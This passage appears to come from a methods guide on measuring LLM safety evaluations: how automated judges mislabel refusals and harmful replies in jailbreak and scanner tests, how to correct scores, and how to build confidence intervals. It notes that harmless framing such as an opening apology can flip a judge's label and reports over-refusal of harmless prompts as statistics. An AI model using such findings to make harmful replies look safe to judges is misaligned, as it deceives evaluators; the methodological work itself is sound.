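A model that writes more like a novelist could therefore look safer without being safer. If 10 in every 100 of its replies are harmful, a judge that misses 12% of the harmful ones finds 8.8, and a judge that misses 36% finds 6.4. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) and Gao both found that adding harmless framing, such as an opening apology, to an otherwise unchanged harmful reply can also flip a judge's label.

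### Changing the judge

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between two models. According to the human labels in the study by Wan and colleagues, the attack worked about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Llama 3 therefore looks safer than Llama 2 under the first judge but less safe under the second. The other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

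Software that scans models for weaknesses has the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner that runs many types of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges use fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases. Erez and colleagues labelled the same replies with these judges and with a prompted model, Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half for six of them.

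The two methods disagreed on 97% of replies to an attack type called "Misleading". Random mistakes can't explain a figure that high, so the methods must have applied almost opposite rules. They disagreed on only about 1% of replies to the "Continuation" attack.

To find out which method was better, Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference for the 22 unstable types. The built-in judges matched it on 72% of replies, a majority vote of three prompted models on 88%, and Grok-4.1 alone on 89%. The built-in judges did better on four attack types, so replacing all of them isn't the best choice. GPT-5.2 agreed with a person on 93% of 200 replies, so it is a reasonable but imperfect reference. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also share mistakes, so the 89% could be too high.

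### Refusal and harm

Judges tend to agree more about refusal than about harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful requests that mixed several languages. In a pilot study, replacing one prompted judge with another raised the share of Gemini replies labelled as unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. Three judges all agreed on whether a reply was a refusal for 97.7% of sampled Gemini replies and 99.6% of sampled DeepSeek replies.

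The harm rate moved so much because the judges' disagreements about harm were mostly in one direction. The second judge labelled as unsafe nearly all the replies that the first had, plus 266 more, which suggests a lower threshold for harm. The judges disagreed about refusal on 49 replies, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so the overall refusal rate barely changed.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also found that two judges agreed more closely on how often models refused harmless prompts than on how often they complied with harmful ones. Across 21 models, the correlation between the judges' estimates was 0.990 for refusals and 0.356 for compliance. On one test, they put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of refusing harmless prompts at 8.61% and 8.71%, but their estimates of its harmful compliance rate differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers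 or indirect help.

This pattern doesn't always hold. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, two judges had about the same κ for refusal (0.65) as for unsafe compliance (0.67). In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the judges' unsafe rates were also much closer than in the pilot, at about 6.9% and 8.5% for Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues then had two people label 185 replies from that experiment. They agreed almost perfectly on both refusal and harm, so harm isn't always hard to label when the rule is clear. Compared with the final human labels, the two automated judges were wrong about refusal on only 3 and 2 replies, and about harm on 7 and 8. Only 15 replies were actually harmful, so the harm errors had a large effect on the harm rate. The judges counted 20 and 21, at least a third too many.

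Refusal is usually easier to label consistently than harm because a judge only has to decide whether the model declined. To label harm, the judge also has to decide whether the content would help someone do damage, and where to draw the line. But refusal is less relevant to safety, which depends on whether the model gives dangerous help. In the worked example, a judge as accurate as those in this last comparison would mislabel about four to six of each model's 400 replies for refusal. Those errors are unlikely to produce a gain of 16 refusals, but even a real gain wouldn't show whether any of the replies that the new model no longer gives were harmful.

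## Correcting a score for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true refusal rate from the measured one. The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

A judge reports a refusal in two situations. Either the model refused and the judge recognised it, or the model did not refuse and the judge wrongly thought it had. Adding the two gives

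observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is the judge quality J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing.

Suppose the judge in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so J is 0.75. The old model's observed refusal rate of 88% then corrects to a true rate of (0.88 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 90.7%. This means the model actually refused about 363 of the 400 prompts. The judge correctly identified 345 of those refusals and wrongly counted 7 of the other 37 replies as refusals, for a total of 352.

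Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language models used as judges. They also gave a method for calculating its margin of error and a rule for dividing up the human labels.

The raw score can be too low or too high, depending on the true refusal rate. With the judge in the example, the two kinds of error cancel when the model refuses 80% of prompts. The score is too low when the model refuses more than that, because the judge misses more refusals than it wrongly counts, and too high when the model refuses less.

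The correction can therefore change one score from a judge a lot and leave another score from the same judge unchanged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, uses a judge to decide whether two reviewers made the same criticism. The judge has an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, so the formula corrects an observed 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed 20% unchanged. Attack success rates are often low, so the correction can change them a lot too.

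The arithmetic is simple, but published corrections can still be wrong. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak method, corrects an attack success rate of 70.6% for a judge with a 12% false alarm rate and a 15% miss rate. The paper reports a corrected rate of about 70%, but its inputs give 80%.

### A gain that comes from the judge

If the judge has the same error rates for both models in the example, their true refusal rates are 90.7% and 96%. Correcting the scores raises the gain from 4 points to 5.3, because the judge's errors had multiplied the true difference by J.

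But the gain could also come entirely from phrasing, as in the earlier keyword example. Suppose the new model refuses exactly the same prompts as the old one but in more formulaic words, so the judge recognises 99.4% of its refusals instead of 95%. The observed refusal rate becomes 0.907 × 0.994 + 0.093 × 0.20, which is 92%. An evaluator who corrects the new model's score with the old model's error rates will report a gain of 5.3 points when the true gain is zero, a larger error than if both scores were left uncorrected.

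Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the systems' scores differ by 14 points. The error rates in the second and third rows follow from the published figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
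| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing J wouldn't reveal the problem either. The evaluator has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks on the same model, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that this can change the attacks' ranking.

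### The uncertainty that correction adds

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw rate appears to be, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Let p be the observed rate from n test replies, and θ the corrected rate. If the calibration set contains m₁ real refusals and m₀ real non-refusals, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ ] / J²

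The square root of the variance, multiplied by 1.96, gives the margin of error for a 95% interval. Lee and colleagues adjust this slightly for small samples. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test replies and 200 calibration replies. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

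Dividing by J² greatly increases the variance when the judge is weak. A J of 0.75 multiplies the variance in the brackets by 1.8, a J of 0.5 by 4 and a J of 0.2 by 25. Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a corrected score is reliable only if J is high enough and the error rates from the calibration set also hold for the model being tested.

A calibration set with very few replies of one kind can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of the judge's specificity for one product catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

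If evaluators can control how many refusals and non-refusals the calibration set contains, Lee and colleagues suggest the ratio

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

They first label a small pilot sample, such as ten replies of each kind, to get rough error rates. For the old model in the example, the rule would divide 200 labels into 157 real refusals and 43 real non-refusals. This split would give the corrected rate a margin of error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.8 for an even split.

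Nobody knows whether a reply is a real refusal until a person has read it. Using the judge's labels to find enough refusals and non-refusals distorts the measured sensitivity and specificity unless the evaluator reweights the sample. For example, if people read only replies that the judge called refusals, the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to make that average more precise. A later version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

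human rate in calibration set + λ × (judge's rate in test set − judge's rate in calibration set)

The original PPI sets λ to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that gives the smallest variance. Suppose people label 200 of the old model's replies, separate from the 400 in the test, and find 180 refusals (90%). The judge labels 87.5% of the same 200 as refusals, and 88% of the 400 test replies, so the test replies seem to include slightly more refusals than the 200. The best λ here is about 0.4, which makes the estimate 90% + 0.4 × (88% − 87.5%), or 90.2%.

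As J approaches zero, the best λ does too, and PPI++ becomes a plain average of the human labels. A useless judge therefore does little harm to the PPI++ estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the old model's true refusal rate, in percentage points. The people-only column uses only the human labels. The first row is especially rough because a sample of 50 would include only about five real non-refusals.

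| Human labels, chosen at random | Rogan–Gladen | People only | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 | ±8.1 | ±6.2 |
| 100 | ±7.6 | ±5.7 | ±4.6 |
| 200 | ±6.2 | ±4.0 | ±3.4 |
| 400 | ±5.3 | ±2.9 | ±2.5 |

In this example, the human labels alone give a better estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ improves on them only modestly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large random samples, even the original PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

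Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 human labels. They used a random 10% for calibration, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to tell us much about which model people prefer.

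But the judges in that experiment were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 41 to 49 human labels in each calibration set would give intervals of at most 26 points without the judge, by the usual formula. The experiment is good evidence that PPI++ is safer than Rogan–Gladen with a poor judge, but not that a poor judge is worth using.

Rogan–Gladen does have one important advantage over PPI++. Lee and colleagues showed that it stays accurate when refusals are more or less common in the calibration set than in the test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI++ can become inaccurate under those conditions. Suppose an evaluator deliberately built a calibration set with half refusals and half non-refusals. The judge in the example would label 57.5% of its responses as refusals. PPI++ with a λ of 0.4 would then estimate the old model's refusal rate at 62%,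 while Rogan–Gladen would still give 90.7%.

Calibration sets often contain extra harmful or difficult replies, because random samples include so few. But the judge probably makes more errors on difficult replies, so adding extra ones would bias both methods. Drawing the calibration set at random from the same model's replies to the same prompts is safest, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

### Using one model's labels for another

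Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. When the same error rates are used for two models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference between them is the observed difference divided by J. Dividing by J also magnifies any part of the observed difference that comes from the judge.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Its answer key gives the true label for every reply, though it isn't a refusal test. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges then read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen, in percentage points.

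| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

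Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but using Qwen's labels for it made it look far worse. The 95% intervals for the difference ran from −49.3 to −19.4 with one judge and from −34.1 to −11.7 with the other, so both excluded the true difference. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval for biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. Its interval with Mistral Large (+5.9 to +23.7) excluded the true value, and its interval with Gemma 4 31B (+4.2 to +22.4) barely included it. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration sample may partly explain the overestimates.

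Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check would have given clear warning for biology. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but shared labels still produced a confident but false advantage for Qwen. As in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, sharing labels can give wrong results even when the values of J are similar.

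Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If the judge's sensitivity is higher for the new model by ΔSe and its specificity by ΔSp, borrowing the old model's error rates shifts the new model's corrected rate by

[ θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp ] / J

where θ is the new model's true rate and J belongs to the old model. With a true refusal rate of 90.7%, a change in sensitivity therefore matters almost ten times as much as an equal change in specificity. That is why a small change in how a model words its refusals can produce the whole gain in the worked example.

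PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because, as Fiedler shows, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when two models share labels. In his simulations, the shared correction was more biased than the raw comparison when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

### Multiplying by precision

Some jailbreak papers use a much simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Gao recommends that papers report this figure next to the raw rate. It removes false alarms but does nothing about harmful replies that the judge missed. The result is

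reported ASR × precision = true ASR × recall

since both sides equal the share of all replies that are harmful and that the judge flagged. The corrected rate is therefore too low whenever the judge misses anything.

In Gao's data, the correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which missed very few harmful replies. It lowers the measured attack success rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. But for Phi-3.5-mini, which missed about a third of the harmful replies, it lowers the rate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low recall.

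Multiplying a score by the judge's precision makes it less accurate when the judge misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags, even if precision is high. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a precision of 94.4%, but most of its errors were missed harms. The published figures imply that it rated 66% of the replies harmful, while people rated 72% harmful. Multiplying by precision lowers the judge's figure to 63%.

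Dividing the result by recall would fix the bias if people had measured both precision and recall on a random sample of the replies being scored. Precision measured on other replies may not apply, because it depends on how common harmful replies are. For example, a judge that flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% when half the replies are harmful, but 49% when one in 20 is.

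*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses precision more carefully. It estimates the classifier's precision at 59% and 54% on two groups of borderline replies and describes the corrected attack success rates as lower bounds. For attacks with many tries per prompt, it estimates the chance that at least one reply was truly harmful. This is a reasonable check on whether false alarms could explain an attack's success, but it can't measure how often the attack really succeeds.

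### How many labels, and for which models

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The same number won't always be enough, because the corrected rate in their example is zero, which cuts the interval off on one side. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, even with unlimited test replies. When they tried the method on real human preferences for six models, the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

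Correcting a score with too few labels can make the estimate worse on average. Fiedler traces this point to Matthias Greiner's 2003 work on disease surveys. In the worked example, the old model's raw score is 2.7 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes that bias but adds random error, and it needs about 200 random labels before its typical error is smaller than the raw score's. It needs even more labels if the judge's mistakes nearly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

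Human labels alone may also give a more precise estimate than a corrected judge score. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same number of human labels directly, assuming unlimited test replies and equal sensitivity and specificity. Whatever the true rate, the correction is more precise only if sensitivity and specificity are at least 85%. At a true refusal rate of 90.7%, they have to be about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

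To compare two models, the evaluator needs human labels for both. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 95% to 99.4% requires roughly 220 real refusals from each model, which means labelling about 240 replies per model. With only 400 replies per model, it may be simpler for people to read all 800, which would take less than 14 hours at a minute each. Correction is more useful when a test produces many thousands of replies and people can read only a small fraction of them.

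A cheaper check for the worked example is to have people read the 80 replies that the judge labelled as non-refusals, 48 from the old model and 32 from the new one. If the new model merely words its refusals differently, they will find that about 18 of the 48 and about 2 of the 32 were really refusals. That leaves about 30 real non-refusals for each model, so the gain disappears. The evaluator should also have people read a random sample of the replies that the judge labelled as refusals, in case the judge wrongly credits one model with refusals more often than the other.

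All these methods treat human labels as correct, but those labels contain errors too. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is least realistic for partial refusals. Their formula extends to three or more labels, so an evaluator can treat partial refusal as a separate category, but then needs enough human-labelled replies in each category to estimate how often the judge confuses it with the others.

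## Confidence intervals for a single refusal rate

Even with a perfect judge, a refusal rate is uncertain, because another 400 prompts or new replies to the same prompts could have given a different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, such as 85% to 91%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times, with new prompts and new replies, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

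### What an interval covers

The usual interval accounts for chance in which prompts were included and in how the model replied to each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, respectively. An evaluator who cares only about these 400 prompts can ignore data noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" over a wider population of similar ones. A claim that a model is safe is about requests in general, so its interval has to include both kinds of noise.

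The interval doesn't account for judge bias, an unrepresentative prompt set or contamination. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that sampling noise shrinks as the test grows, but that a language model used as a judge can also add bias. More prompts don't remove that bias, and they can make a biased score look more certain. With the judge from the previous section, an observed refusal rate of 88% corresponds to a true rate of 90.7%. The interval from 400 prompts includes 90.7%, but with 4,000 prompts it would run from 87.0% to 89.0% and exclude the true rate.

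### The binomial formula

If the prompts are independent draws from the population, the standard error of an observed refusal rate p on n prompts is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the old model in the worked example, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 88% ± 3.2 points, or 84.8% to 91.2%. The new model's interval is 92% ± 2.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so the old model would need about 4,000 for a margin of one point.

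### Scores close to 100%

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which averages of many independent results approximately follow (the central limit theorem). The approximation is poor when a score depends on only a few failures, as many safety scores do. If a model refuses every prompt, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

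In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to measure how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

That average understates the problem for safety scores, because most of the simulated rates were far from 0% and 100%. By direct calculation, the interval from 100 prompts contains a true refusal rate of 98% only about 87% of the time. The main reason is that a model with this rate refuses all 100 prompts in 13% of tests, and the interval then has zero width. For a true rate of 99%, coverage falls to 63%.

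The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is much more reliable. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but it calculates the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed rate. A model with a true rate of 98% can easily refuse 100 prompts out of 100, so 98% stays in the interval after a perfect score. With z = 1.96, the limits are

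[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 100 prompts, this interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time when that rate is 98%, and about 92% of the time when it is 99%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each refusal rate seemed before the test. If all rates seemed equally plausible, the distribution after 352 refusals and 48 other replies is Beta(353, 49). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

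| Prompts refused | Binomial formula | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 of 400 | 84.8–91.2% | 84.4–90.8% | 84.4–90.8% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

The choice of method makes little difference to the interval for the old model's score but a much larger difference in the other two rows. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is usually wider than necessary.

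The prior matters most when a test finds no failures. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each prompt because a model is expected to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or almost never. If the same prior were used for the overall refusal rate, 400 refusals out of 400 would put the failure rate below 0.48% with 95% probability. The uniform prior would put it below 0.74%.

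### A perfect score

There is a simple rule for tests without failures. If a model fails on a share f of requests, it gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three. No failures in 400 prompts still allows a failure rate of about 0.75%, or 7,500 failures per million harmful requests. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a model would have to get through 3,000 prompts without a failure.

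The rule assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit for 400 prompts rises to 0.94%. The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent, and this assumption is often a bigger problem.

### Prompts that come in clusters

A cluster is a group of prompts so alike that a model tends to treat them the same way, such as near-copies or rewordings of one request. Four prompts from one cluster give less information than four unrelated prompts. If every cluster has m prompts, and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

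design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 400 prompts consist of 100 clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. If the old model fails to refuse one prompt, it has a 56% chance of failing on another from the same cluster, instead of 12%. The design effect is 2.5, which widens the interval by a factor of √2.5, from ±3.2 to ±5.0 points. The 400 prompts are as informative as 160 independent ones. For scores near 100%, using this smaller number as n in the Wilson formula is a reasonable approximation.

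Real clusters vary in size, and the evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs only the results and a list of which prompts belong together:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (rᵢ − p)(rⱼ − p) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and rᵢ is 1 if the model refused prompt i and 0 if it didn't. The sum covers every pair of different prompts in the same cluster, counted in both orders. Pairs with the same result increase the clustered standard error, and pairs with different results reduce it. For the old model, a pair of failures adds 0.77 to the sum and a pair of refusals adds 0.01, so the sum depends mostly on whether failures occur in the same cluster.

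Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on capability tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) provides similar evidence from a safety test with 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse, each turned into 20 prompts. The test measured how often five models gave technical details. The third column below shows intervals from the binomial formula, calculated as if all 480 prompts were independent. The last column shows the paper's intervals, which account for the clustering of prompts by scenario.

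| Model | Replies with technical details | Interval if prompts were independent | Interval with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 6.6–11.7% | 3.1–16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21.5% | 17.8–25.1% | 13.8–29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 32.4–41.0% | 24.8–49.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 44.7–53.6% | 43.3–54.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 59.7–68.3% | 54.6–73.1% |

Accounting for clustering makes Gemini's interval 2.8 times as wide but DeepSeek's only 1.3 times as wide, although both models received the same prompts. Gemini's failures were more concentrated in certain scenarios. The correlation therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts, and evaluators should estimate it separately for each model where possible.

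Clustering also makes a perfect score less informative. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no technical details in reply to any of the 80 prompts on pathogen biology, which were 20 versions each of four scenarios. If the prompts were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate there below about 4%. But if the model treated all versions of a scenario alike, the test would amount to four independent prompts, and a failure rate as high as 53% would be compatible with the result.

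### More replies or more prompts

Several replies to one prompt also form a cluster, so an evaluator can't treat them as separate prompts. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part between prompts and a part within them. With n independent prompts and K replies to each,

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

The variance between prompts measures how much the probability of refusal differs across prompts. The variance within prompts measures how much the model varies between refusing and not refusing the same prompt. For a prompt that the model refuses with probability q, this variance is q(1 − q), and the formula uses its average over all prompts.

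In one earlier example, the old model always answered the same 48 prompts, so all its variance is between prompts. In another, the new model refused 80 of the prompts with a probability of 60% each and always refused the rest. Its variance within prompts is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.048, and its variance between prompts is 0.0256. The margins of error, in percentage points, are then:

| Test | Old model | New model |
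|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 reply each | ±3.2 | ±2.7 |
| 400 prompts, 5 replies each | ±3.2 | ±1.8 |
| 400 prompts, 100 replies each | ±3.2 | ±1.6 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 reply each | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |

Extra replies to the same prompts reduce only the variance within prompts. They do not narrow the old model's margin of error, and for the new model even 100 replies per prompt narrow it less than 2,000 different prompts would. An evaluator who wrongly treated five replies to each of 400 prompts as 2,000 independent results would report a margin of ±1.4 points for the old model instead of ±3.2.

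Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to remove the randomness. If each of the new model's 80 uncertain prompts always got its more likely result, a refusal, at temperature 0, the model would refuse all 400 prompts. The score would then be 8 points too high for a product that runs at the original temperature.

Adding versions of the same request also reduces the standard error much less than adding new requests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems made from templates, where the correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard error by only about 2%.

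### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test's own results. With 100 clusters, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each cluster keeps all its prompts and replies. The evaluator calculates the refusal rate for the new sample, repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Zhu and colleagues calculated their intervals this way, with scenarios as the clusters.

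Miller says the bootstrap is unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, since the formulas give the same information. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores, such as any-of-K rates or averages over several prompt sets. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which introduces a defence against harmful requests spread over a conversation, uses Wilson intervals for individual test sets and a bootstrap over harmful behaviours for their average. If several conversations in one set concern the same behaviour, the Wilson intervals are too narrow.

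A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation among the items the evaluator resamples. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, resamples its 80 claims and reports a refusal rate of 52.8% for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 52.3% to 53.3%. An interval this narrow means that the refusal rate hardly differs from claim to claim, but it doesn't show how much the rate would change with other kinds of request.

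The bootstrap also fails when there are few clusters. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 mathematics problems, varying the number of templates the problems came from, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool.

| Templates in the test | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring clusters | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
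| 50 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, coverage of the cluster bootstrap fell to 53% when the tasks came from two code repositories, and to zero when they came from one, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. With 24 scenarios, the intervals from Zhu and colleagues are probably slightly too narrow, but much better than intervals that ignore the clusters.

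One remedy is to take the correlation from a larger pilot test or from other models' results on the same prompts. Qiu estimated the correlation from separate problems and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 93% with ten templates. This correction is only rough, because the results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a correlation taken from another model may be badly wrong.

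Another remedy is a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own refusal rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only this method had the right coverage at every test size, and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. They generated the data from the same kind of model, which favoured the Bayesian method, but the method also did well when they changed the distribution of true rates. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers a similar framework for evaluations with several levels of grouping.

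### What papers report

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the same 16% more broadly, as papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review may miss benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and the share could be different for those.

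Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but a disclaimer was enough to count, so this figure isn't comparable with the 16%. They write that safety benchmarks typically give point estimates without confidence intervals, but they don't say how many do. One of their examples is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which reports an 89% refusal rate with no interval. StrongREJECT is an exception and reports 95% intervals. More recently, *Safety for Whom?* states that its evaluation code produces no confidence intervals.

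### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Researchers disagree about how to present uncertainty. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, along with the number of questions and clusters. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) objects to graphs whose error bars extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does.

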